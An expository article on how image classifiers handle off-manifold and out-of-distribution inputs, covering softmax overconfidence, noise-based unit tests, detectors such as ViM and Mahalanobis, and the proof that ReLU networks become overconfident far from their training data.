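# Off-manifold test inputs for classifiers: targeted generation and random noise

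## What is an off-manifold input, and what should a classifier do with one?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a scanned digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. An off-manifold input lies outside the region of input space where real data of the relevant kind concentrate. A classifier in use can receive such inputs from a faulty camera or from somebody who wants to cause an error. Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples and usually test it on more examples from the same source, which measures how often it is right about ordinary data but not how it handles off-manifold inputs. Testers therefore make off-manifold inputs on purpose, to find out whether the classifier returns confident answers where its training gives no basis for any.

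Testing a classifier only on ordinary data assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which engineers build as if no other classes existed. The assumption also affects the model's output.

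### From scores to probabilities

A classifier with K classes is a function that takes an input x and returns K numbers, z₁ to z_K, one score for each class. (The field calls these scores logits.) A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a picture gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax takes the exponentials of the scores, which are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11, to get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one for any input. A picture of television static also gets three scores, and softmax splits all the probability among cat, dog and horse, with nothing left for "none of these".

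The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67 for cat, although every class has scored badly. Because the exponential grows fast, modest changes in the scores have large effects. Tripling the original scores to 6, 3 and 0 raises the probability of cat to 0.95.

The classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities. With ten classes it can't fall below 10%, its value when all ten probabilities are equal, and in practice it is rarely close to that low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and measured an average confidence of 91%. They attribute such results partly to the exponential. Another reason is that each class's region of input space has no outer edge and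 extends far past the training data, as Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) point out in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*.

### The data manifold

The digits in that experiment came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values, or a point in 784-dimensional space. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Almost none of these images show anything recognisable. Setting the pixels at random produces static, and someone could keep doing so for the age of the universe without seeing a recognisable 7.

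Real digits differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and loop size. A 7 tilted by one degree is still a plausible 7. The manifold hypothesis extends this idea to data in general. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives one version of the hypothesis, in which high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface generalised to any number of dimensions. It resembles a crumpled sheet of paper, where two coordinates locate any point on the sheet even though the sheet occupies three-dimensional space. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not itself a natural image, so the region containing natural images, like the crumpled sheet, cannot be flat.

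In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how many dimensions the sheet has from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows roughly as r to the power d, so d can be estimated from these distances. They got between 7 and 13 for MNIST, depending on how many neighbours they used, and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image.

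These figures are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, because we have only finitely many images and the estimator relies on the assumption that they lie on a surface. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial and grant that we cannot be sure a given dataset resembles a sample from near a manifold. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets are better described as several disconnected manifolds with different dimensions. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, showed that finite, noisy data can establish, under stated assumptions, that some smooth manifold lies close to the set the data come from, but cannot establish that this set is itself a manifold.

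Random noise is far from the digits however the digit manifold is defined, so uncertainty about where the manifold ends hardly matters for it. That uncertainty matters a good deal for an image one small step away from a real 5, and a tester needs a separate check on whether such an image is on the manifold.

### Three kinds of unusual input

Consider a digit classifier and three images that its training set would not contain.

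Adding nearly any faint pattern to an image of a handwritten 5 makes it an off-manifold input, even if the digit is still easy to read. If the manifold has 13 dimensions at that point and the image has 784 pixels, a step in a random direction has on average 13/784 of its squared length, less than 2%, along the manifold, and the rest points away from it. A pattern chosen to change the classifier's answer is called an adversarial perturbation. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied these perturbations on images of letters that a program had drawn from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. For almost every perturbed image, the nearest point on the manifold was the original image, so the perturbation was roughly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same result with real handwriting, though there they had to approximate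 the manifold from neighbouring images.

However, adversarial perturbations don't always leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues also found some that stayed on it, such as an 8 with its tail removed. In the experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), approximately on-manifold adversarial examples succeeded more often than off-manifold ones.

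The next image is meaningless static, far from every digit. The last is a neatly handwritten letter K, which has the strokes and blank background of other handwriting but belongs to none of the ten classes.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when the process behind the training data would not produce it. The K is OOD for a digit classifier. Whether it is also off-manifold depends on which manifold one means, since it lies on the manifold of handwritten characters but off the narrower manifold of digits. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) takes the wider view for photographs. It treats two collections of everyday photographs with different classes as both lying on the manifold of natural images, even though each is OOD for a classifier trained on the other. The wider view is more useful here because it distinguishes the K from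 the static. An input can also be off-manifold without being OOD. A manifold holds nearly all real data of its kind, but not all of it, so a digit smeared by a wet sleeve may lie off the manifold even though the ordinary process of writing and scanning produced it.

### What the right answer is

The classifier should keep the label for the perturbed 5, because people still read it as a 5. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) makes the same observation about adversarial images generally. The classifier should reject the static and the K or, if it has no means of rejecting inputs, report a confidence near the minimum. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction in different terms. Under covariate shift, where the paper places adversarial examples, the inputs change but the set of labels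 does not, and the usual question is whether the classifier still labels the inputs correctly. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, and the model should make no prediction.

As the pattern on the 5 gets stronger, the image moves further from the manifold until, as Malinin and Gales describe, only noise remains. At some point the right answer changes from "5" to rejection, but there is no agreement on where. Researchers differ even about small changes. Vernekar and colleagues train their classifier with an extra class for inputs to reject, and they fill it partly with real images moved a short way off the manifold, mostly by altering background pixels. A classifier that learned to reject all such images could fail a robustness test that requires the original label. Whether to reject or label these images depends on what happens to rejected inputs. If a clerk looks at them, rejecting a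 legible 5 takes a few seconds of the clerk's time. A warning may be useful even when the label should stand. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system working at night, where the categories are familiar but the system can be expected to perform worse.

A handwritten capital O can match a zero pixel for pixel, so no classifier can reject one and accept the other. Some of the errors in any test with letters therefore come from the test itself.

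A more basic objection to expecting low confidence on a K is that softmax probabilities measure uncertainty about which known class is right, not about whether any of them is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can return a confident answer, and nothing in its training discouraged this. Conversely, a scrawl halfway between 4 and 9 deserves low confidence although it is an ordinary input. They conclude that a classifier trained only on the known classes cannot be relied on to spot unknown ones. This seems right in principle, but confidence is still a usable signal on many datasets, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified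 ones, even when it is high on both.

### Measuring rejection

An OOD detector consists of a score and a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence as the score and rejects every input whose confidence is below the threshold. Researchers often use two measures of how well a detector works.

Suppose a tester runs 20 digits and 10 letters through a classifier. One digit gets a confidence of 0.45, four get 0.80 and fifteen get 0.99. Seven letters get 0.50, two get 0.90 and one gets 0.999. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the 20 digits (95%) and three of the ten letters. The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, here 30%.

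The other measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so guessing would give 50%. The digit at 0.45 doesn't score higher than any letter, the four at 0.80 score higher than seven letters each, and the fifteen at 0.99 score higher than nine each. The digit therefore scores higher in 163 of the 200 possible digit-letter pairs, which makes the AUROC 81.5%.

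Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a classifier can be very confident about noise and still do well on it. In the experiment where noise got an average confidence of 91%, the AUROC was 90%, since most real digits scored higher still. The two measures can also disagree sharply. Vernekar and colleagues report both for plain softmax confidence:

| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | FPR at 95% | AUROC |
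|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 93.6% |
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Clothing | Gaussian noise | 99.1% | 80.0% |

Gaussian noise is static in which each pixel's brightness comes from a bell curve. In the last row, a detector that accepts 95% of the clothing would also accept nearly all the noise, even though the AUROC of 80% looks tolerable. This can happen when the noise scores below most of the clothing but above the least confident 5% of it.

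### The families of test

A second dataset is often enough to test for unknown classes, as with the letters. Artificial inputs come from four families of methods. Noise tests draw inputs from a fixed random distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier. The other three families are targeted, using the classifier's outputs or a model of the data to choose what to test. Each family treats one of the answers above as correct, and a result means little unless that answer suits the inputs.

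| Family | Looks at the classifier? | Behaviour it takes as correct | Failure it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise and simple synthetic images | No | Reject, or low confidence | Confident answers far from all real data |
| Search for high-confidence inputs | Yes | Reject, or low confidence | Fooling inputs: images meaningless to people that get high confidence, however rare |
| Small adversarial perturbations | Yes | Keep the label | A changed answer one short step from a real input |
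| Generative models | Sometimes | Keep the label if people still recognise the class, otherwise reject | Wrong or overconfident answers near the edge of the data |

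## What can random noise and simple synthetic images reveal?

A noise test is the easiest way to test a classifier on off-manifold inputs. A few lines of code generate the images, and nobody has to label them because none of them shows anything, so the classifier should reject them all. The tester still has to choose a noise distribution, and that choice determines which failures the test can find.

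### The recipes

Each pixel in a colour image has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, scaled here from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Photographs have regularities that random values lack. Each photograph has its own mix of colours, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and sharp edges separate objects. A method for generating synthetic images preserves some of these properties and removes others.

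Uniform noise draws every value independently, with all brightnesses equally likely. Neighbouring pixels are therefore unrelated, and every image has the same flat spread of brightness.

Gaussian noise images can look quite different depending on the standard deviation of the noise. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced a detector called ODIN and tested it on 10,000 noise images with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Before clipping, about 31% of the values are below 0 and another 31% are above 1, so more than 60% end up as exactly 0 or 1, and the images look like harsh static. With a standard deviation of 0.05 instead, hardly any values need clipping, and the images are nearly plain grey with a faint grain.

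Shuffling the pixels of a real photograph preserves the exact proportions of its colours, and therefore its average brightness and contrast, but destroys everything that depends on position.

In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, but the image contains no objects. The tester blurs an image of uniform noise, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels averages so many values that the spread of the blurred image falls below 1% of the brightness range. The tester therefore rescales the image so that its darkest value is 0 and its brightest is 1, which gives cloudy patches without sharp edges.

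Plain images go further, since all their pixels are the same. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, put 17 recipes of these various kinds together as a set of "OOD unit-tests". (Programmers use the term unit test for a small automatic check on one part of a program.)

| Test | Recipe | What the images share with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Draw every value evenly from 0 to 1 | Almost nothing |
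| Gaussian noise | Draw every value from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and a standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.5, then clip | Almost nothing |
| Rademacher noise | Set every value to 0 or 1 with equal chance | Almost nothing |
| Shuffled pixels | Shuffle the pixels of an ImageNet photograph | The exact mix of colours |
| Smoothed shuffled pixels | Shuffle, then blur by 1 to 8 pixels | Average colour, similar neighbours |
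| Smooth noise | Blur uniform noise by 10 to 85 pixels, then stretch to the full range | Similar neighbours, full contrast |
| Smooth noise+ | As above, but stretch each colour channel separately | Similar neighbours, full contrast in each colour |
| Smooth colour | Blur uniform noise, then scale it to vary around one random colour | Similar neighbours, a dominant colour |
| Blobs | Set values to 1 (70%) or 0 (30%), blur by 1.5 to 4 pixels, then set values below 0.75 to 0 | Patches with edges |
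| Black; white | Set every value to 0; to 1 | Similar neighbours, as in a clear sky |
| Grey; single colour | Fill the image with one random shade; with one random colour | Similar neighbours, as in a clear sky |
| Tricolour; primary tricolour | Fill three equal stripes with random colours; with colours whose values are all 0 or 1 | Flat areas with straight edges |
| Horizontal stripes; vertical stripes | Fill 4 to 20 equal stripes with random colours | Flat areas with straight edges |

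Generating more images with one method does not make up for leaving out other methods. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 50,000 values in each colour channel. If these values are uniform noise between 0 and 1, their average almost always lies between 0.496 and 0.504. Even ten thousand such images will therefore never include a dark or reddish one. From a distance they all look the same mid-grey, so a classifier that fails only on dark images will pass the test.

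### The unit tests and their results

Bitterwolf and colleagues made 400 images for each of the 17 tests, matching the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet files. They ran the images on 26 classifiers for ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, combined with 11 detection methods. A detector fails a test if its FPR at 95% is above 10%, and a strong detector should fail none. For comparison, they built NINCO, which has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. They checked every photograph by eye because many older OOD collections contained ImageNet objects.

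Some detection methods, including plain confidence, use only the classifier's scores. Others use the features, which are the numbers (often around a thousand) that the network computes just before the scores. Three of these methods matter most for the results.

The Mahalanobis method averages the features of the training images in each class to get a class mean μ, and estimates one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class means. For a new image with features h, it computes the distance to each class mean,

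$$d(h, \mu) = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu),$$

and rejects the image if even the smallest distance is too large. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. The relative Mahalanobis method subtracts from this result the distance to the mean of all training images together, using the covariance of the whole set.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) assumes that the features of ordinary images lie mostly in a subspace with fewer dimensions. It measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside that subspace, scales the result to the size of a typical top class score, and uses it as the score of an invented extra class. ViM then applies softmax to all the scores and rejects the image if the extra class has a high probability.

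All three methods can do well on photographs. On a vision transformer (a common network design) with extra training on a larger version of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis method accepted 27.5% of the NINCO photographs, averaged over classes, compared with 51.9% for plain confidence. But each method failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Two methods that use the feature vector's direction but not its length each failed more than one test on seven classifiers.

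How well a method works depends on the network it is paired with. On one BiT network, also with extra training, the ranking is reversed. Plain confidence failed 11 of the 17 tests and accepted 93% of the smoothed shuffled-pixel images, while ViM and both Mahalanobis methods failed none. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that on black, white and grey images these three methods are trustworthy only with a few networks, among them the vision transformers with extra training. That conclusion overstates ViM's reliability, because on one of those transformers it rejected black images but accepted every white image and 46% of the greys. This pattern would fit a detector that accepts brighter shades and rejects darker ones.

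### One detector in detail

The next table gives the percentage of images that four detectors accept. All four use the same ConvNeXt, another common network design, which also had extra training on the larger ImageNet. The cosine method uses the angle between the image's features and the nearest class mean.

| Detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Rademacher noise | Horizontal stripes | NINCO photographs |
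|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 47.2 |
| ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 41.2 | 0 | 41.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 42.5 | 0 | 49.6 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.2 |

ViM performs best on the photographs, but it accepts every plain black, white and grey image. This failure is easy to miss because ViM accepts only 0.5% of the single-colour images (two out of 400).

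Both results can hold, even though black is a single colour, because the single-colour test draws the red, green and blue values independently and so rarely produces black or anything close to grey. In black, white and every grey the three values are equal, which happens in one random colour out of 65,536 with 256 levels per channel. Only about 0.7% of random colours have all three values within 0.05 of one another. A detector that accepts greys and near-greys but rejects every other colour would therefore score close to 0.5% on the single-colour test, and the two images that were accepted may well have been near-greys. A tester who drops the black images as a special case of single colours would miss the failure.

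The result on black images can only be 0% or 100% because the 400 files, though they differ in size and format, become the same input once the software resizes them for the network.

Bitterwolf and colleagues count failed tests because an average can hide complete failure on one of them. ViM on this ConvNeXt accepts every black frame, yet its average acceptance rate over all 17 tests is about 20%, the same as if it had accepted a fifth of the images in each test. An average also weights the tests as if we knew how often each kind of image would appear in use, which nobody knows for many applications. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests next to the results on photographs, without combining them.

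Counting failures has weaknesses too. Black, white and grey count as three failures here, although they probably have one cause. Users can change the suggested 10% limit, but with that limit, a detector that accepts 9% of the images in every test has no failures. The individual results are more useful than the total, especially to someone who knows which faults a particular camera tends to have.

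### Why plain images get through

In *Mahalanobis++*, two of the same researchers, Müller and Hein (2025), traced the Mahalanobis failures to the length of the feature vector. They found that on many networks this length varies much more, both between and within classes, than the method assumes. On such networks, images with longer feature vectors get larger distances, whether or not they belong to a known class. Artificially lengthening the feature vectors of OOD photographs improved detection, and shortening them worsened it. Plain images vary little in colour, so they often produce only weak responses in the network. Their feature vectors are then short, and the detector accepts them.

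The proposed remedy is to divide every feature vector by its own length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Three networks that had failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests then failed none. Across all 39 networks, the number that failed no test rose from 4 to 19. The other 20 still failed at least one, and 16 of those had trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. One ConvNeXt without extra training went from 16 failures to 15, so feature length cannot be the whole explanation.

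Detectors based on generative models have a similar weakness. A generative model can estimate an image's likelihood, meaning how probable the image is under the model, and a detector can reject images with low likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) compares such detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and finds the highest likelihoods on simple photographs with constant backgrounds. A detector that rejects only low likelihoods would presumably accept a blank image as well. Rejecting images with unusually high or low likelihoods could fix this, but in the same comparison, that rule flagged the plain photographs as the most suspicious, although they were ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

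### Is noise too easy, or too unrealistic?

Anyone can tell static from a photograph, but a classifier may not, so noise tests can still be informative. Bitterwolf and colleagues give these tests a limited role. They describe their unit tests as inputs that any good detector should catch, and leave them out of their summary figures because they do not represent a varied set of photographs. The ODIN experiments used networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table shows the FPR at 95% for plain confidence, with the lowest and highest results on five sets of OOD photographs in the last column.

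| Network | Training data | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | OOD photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 23.5% | 33.6–40.8% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 35.0–45.6% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 95.4% | 88.3% | 67.8–84.8% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 66.6–82.7% |

Noise was easier to reject than photographs for the CIFAR-10 networks, but harder to reject than any of the five sets of photographs for the CIFAR-100 networks. The same network design accepted 0.3% of the noise after training on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% of the same noise after training on CIFAR-100, a difference that could not have been predicted by looking at the noise.

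ODIN divides the scores by a large constant before softmax, which flattens the probabilities, and shifts each image slightly in the direction that raises confidence, which tends to raise it more for ordinary images than for OOD ones. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it cut the acceptance of Gaussian noise from 95.4% to 0.2%. However, Liang and colleagues chose its settings for each kind of OOD input using 1,000 images of that kind, so the detector had already been tuned on this kind of noise. They report that the choice of tuning images makes little difference. The detector still accepted 44.3% of one set of photographs.

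The other objection, that deployed systems never receive such images, is mostly fair for colour static, since few camera faults would give every pixel an independent random colour. But a system can receive black, white or grey images when its camera fails or something covers the lens, which is the reason Bitterwolf and colleagues give for concern. A camera that stays covered keeps sending similar frames, and a detector that accepts the first will probably accept the rest. Real sensors add a little noise, so these frames are not perfectly black. A tester with access to the camera can record some with the lens cap on and add them to the test.

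Unrealistic images can also expose a fault that affects realistic ones. Correcting for feature length reduced failures on synthetic images and improved detection on photographs. Across the 44 networks Müller and Hein compared on NINCO, the average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The Mahalanobis method on the vision transformer was the best combination on NINCO and passed every unit test, but it still accepted 98% of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which classifiers often mistake for a sea lion. Noise looks nothing like a fur seal, so there is no reason to expect that a method that rejects noise will also reject fur seals. A method that passes may also still accept adversarial noise, which a search has altered to raise the classifier's confidence.

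### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Some recent studies still use noise tests. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) generates clipped Gaussian noise for its CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose a detector that measures the gap between the top score and the others. They evaluate it on photographs, including NINCO, and use random noise only to choose how many scores to include. As ViM's results on the ConvNeXt showed, a good result on photographs doesn't establish how a detector handles a black frame, so users of newer methods would still have to run the unit tests.

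CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, can classify images without further training. It compares a picture with the sentence "A photo of a ..." for each class and picks the most similar. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two versions as detectors. When they used the highest similarity as the score, the smaller version failed 15 of the 17 unit tests and the larger one failed 14. When they first put the similarities through softmax, the smaller version failed one test and the larger one failed none. This is probably because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so an image that is equally similar to every caption gets low confidence however high the similarities are. But the softmax detectors wrongly accepted many of the photographs in NINCO, 79.8% for the smaller version and 67.1% for the larger one.

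Classifiers that start from CLIP and then train on ImageNet classes did badly on simple synthetic images under the original Mahalanobis method. Müller and Hein list three of them, which failed 14, 7 and 4 tests. None of the three failed any tests after the correction for length, which takes little compute.

In tests of newer vision-language models, which write free text about an image, "noise" often means damage to a real photograph. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, gave eight captioning models photographs with added blur, compression and other damage. They scored each caption by how close its meaning was to human-written captions, with 1 for identical meaning. The models' average scores were between 0.53 and 0.80 on clean photographs, and the score fell as low as 0.23 under heavy JPEG compression. A damaged photograph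 still has a correct caption, so these scores measure how much of the photograph the model could still recognize. A captioning model can correctly write that a blank image shows nothing, which a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot do. A test with blank or random-noise images would count how often the captioning model describes objects anyway.

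## Why are classifiers confident far from their training data?

ReLU networks, a common kind of network, are highly confident far from their training data because of how they compute their outputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Multiplying an image raises its brightness and contrast, eventually beyond what a screen can display.

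### The proof

Each unit in a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. For a given input, some units are therefore on and the rest are off. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single one. The score of class k is then

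$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where v_k holds one weight per pixel and a_k is a constant. Functions of this form are called affine. When a unit switches on or off, the weights and constants change. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns of on and off, so it has only finitely many sets of weights. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and some of these polytopes extend to infinity.

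Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx form a straight ray from the origin. A polytope is convex, meaning that the line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that has left a polytope can't come back. With finitely many polytopes, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

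The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. The logit of the class with the largest v_k · x therefore exceeds all the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

If two classes' scores differ by 0.4 at scale 1, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. If the gap grows in proportion to the scale, it reaches 4 at scale 10 and the confidence rises to about 98%, although the larger input is no more typical of the class. Constant terms can delay this effect, and confidence may fall before it rises. For example, if the gap at scale α is 0.4α − 2, the network is about 83% confident in the other class at scale 1, 50% confident in each class at scale 5, and about 98% confident in the first class at scale 15.

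The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights v in any polytope. If the two leading classes had the same weights, the gap between their scores would stay constant and they would keep sharing the probability. Even with different weights, two classes can tie along exceptional directions, so the result holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. This is possible in principle, for example in a region where every unit of some layer is off.

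### How far is far enough?

The theorem gives no figure for the scale at which confidence becomes extreme, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They took 10,000 images of uniform noise and searched for the smallest factor, starting from 1, by which each image had to be multiplied to get 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range from 0 to 1 and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. They repeated this with networks also trained to give low confidence on noise.

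| Measurement | Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Normal | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | With noise | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Clipped images above 95% confidence | Normal | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Clipped images above 95% confidence | With noise | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

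The normally trained MNIST network becomes overconfident quite close to its training data. Training with noise raised the median factor on MNIST to three quadrillion, which no input is likely to reach, but it didn't change the factor on CIFAR-100. Such training can move the failure further from the data, but the theorem still applies to the trained network.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images, because pixel values have a maximum. An image with one value at full brightness can't be scaled up without leaving the valid range. Clipping moves the scaled images off the ray, so the results on clipped images are separate evidence. At a factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 is clipped to 1, which leaves about 88% of the values at full brightness and the image nearly white with darker specks. Normally trained networks were overconfident on almost all of the clipped images. But the search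 used the classifier's confidence to choose a factor for each image, so this is a simple targeted method rather than a noise test, and the percentages don't estimate how often unmodified noise would produce overconfidence.

### Why changing the temperature doesn't help

Dividing all the scores by a fixed temperature before softmax, as in ODIN, only changes the scale at which the network becomes confident. In the two-class example, a temperature of 1,000 shrinks the gap between the scores at scale 10 from 4 to 0.004, and confidence drops to 50.1%. But at scale 10,000 the original gap is 4,000, so dividing by 1,000 leaves a gap of 4 and confidence is back at 98%.

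With two classes, a higher temperature lowers the confidence of ordinary and OOD inputs alike but keeps their order, so a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs accepts the same OOD inputs as before. With more classes the order can change, so a higher temperature may improve detection on ordinary images, but the gaps along a ray still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN's other step, shifting the input in the direction that raises confidence, doesn't help here either.

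### Inputs with no upper limit

The theorem is most directly relevant to inputs with no fixed maximum, such as time, distance or a laboratory measurement. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) showed that scaling up a single feature can be enough to produce a confident prediction. A patient record with one value entered in the wrong unit might get such a prediction even if everything else is ordinary. This version of the theorem has a stricter condition, that in the final polytope the feature's weights for the classes are all nonzero and all different.

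They also studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks and use disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. Under a similar condition, the usual uncertainty scores level off as the feature grows, so the ensemble's uncertainty doesn't keep rising with distance from the training data. This result is weaker than the one for a single network, because the scores can level off at high uncertainty if the networks disagree.

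In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) train a network to predict the stage of the disease from a brain scan, a person's earlier records and the time of the prediction. They trained it on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested it on people from the same study in 2016 to 2022 and 2023 to 2025, so the time input was well outside the training range. To reduce overconfidence on such inputs, they treat the weights of the last layer as uncertain and average over many plausible values. As the features grow, the scores from these different weights also spread apart, which limits the average confidence. Hoffmann and Klein prove that this makes the model less overconfident far outside the training range than the same model with fixed weights. It also predicted better on the later data, though those comprise only 103 observations.

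### Unfamiliar images at ordinary brightness

Classifiers often seem to become less confident when an image is far from the training data because its content is unfamiliar, rather than because it is unusually bright. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, with changes such as blurring, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

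Kang and colleagues trace this to the size of the features. Later layers respond strongly to the combinations of features that occur in training. Unfamiliar inputs mostly lack these combinations, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constants dominate the output, which is then close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Short feature vectors lead to both low confidence and small distances, so the same mechanism may explain why, on the ConvNeXt discussed earlier, plain confidence rejected every black, white and grey image while the Mahalanobis method accepted them all.

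Predictions do not always move toward the blind guess. Adversarial perturbations of digits produced larger features and moved the predictions away from it. One kind of random noise had the same effect when added to photographs of faces given to a network that estimates age. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated rough texture as wrinkles. The CIFAR-100 networks that accepted nearly all Gaussian noise are another reason not to rely on this tendency.

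Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why softmax confidence works as well as it does at detecting unfamiliar images, with AUROCs from 75% to 99% in common tests. They found that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features, or features in unusual combinations. Both tend to lower confidence when the class weights are evenly spread out, as they roughly are in trained networks. Failures came less from runaway growth of the scores than from overlap, where the network gives an unfamiliar image much the same features as a training image. For example, a network that gives a letter K the features of a digit will be confident about it at any brightness. The theorem therefore explains only a small part of the problem for realistic images.

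### Transformers and normalised features

The proof covers piecewise affine networks. Convolutional layers, residual connections and max pooling qualify, but the standard transformer does not. It multiplies together quantities computed from the input, typically uses a smooth activation function called GELU instead of ReLU, and contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation.

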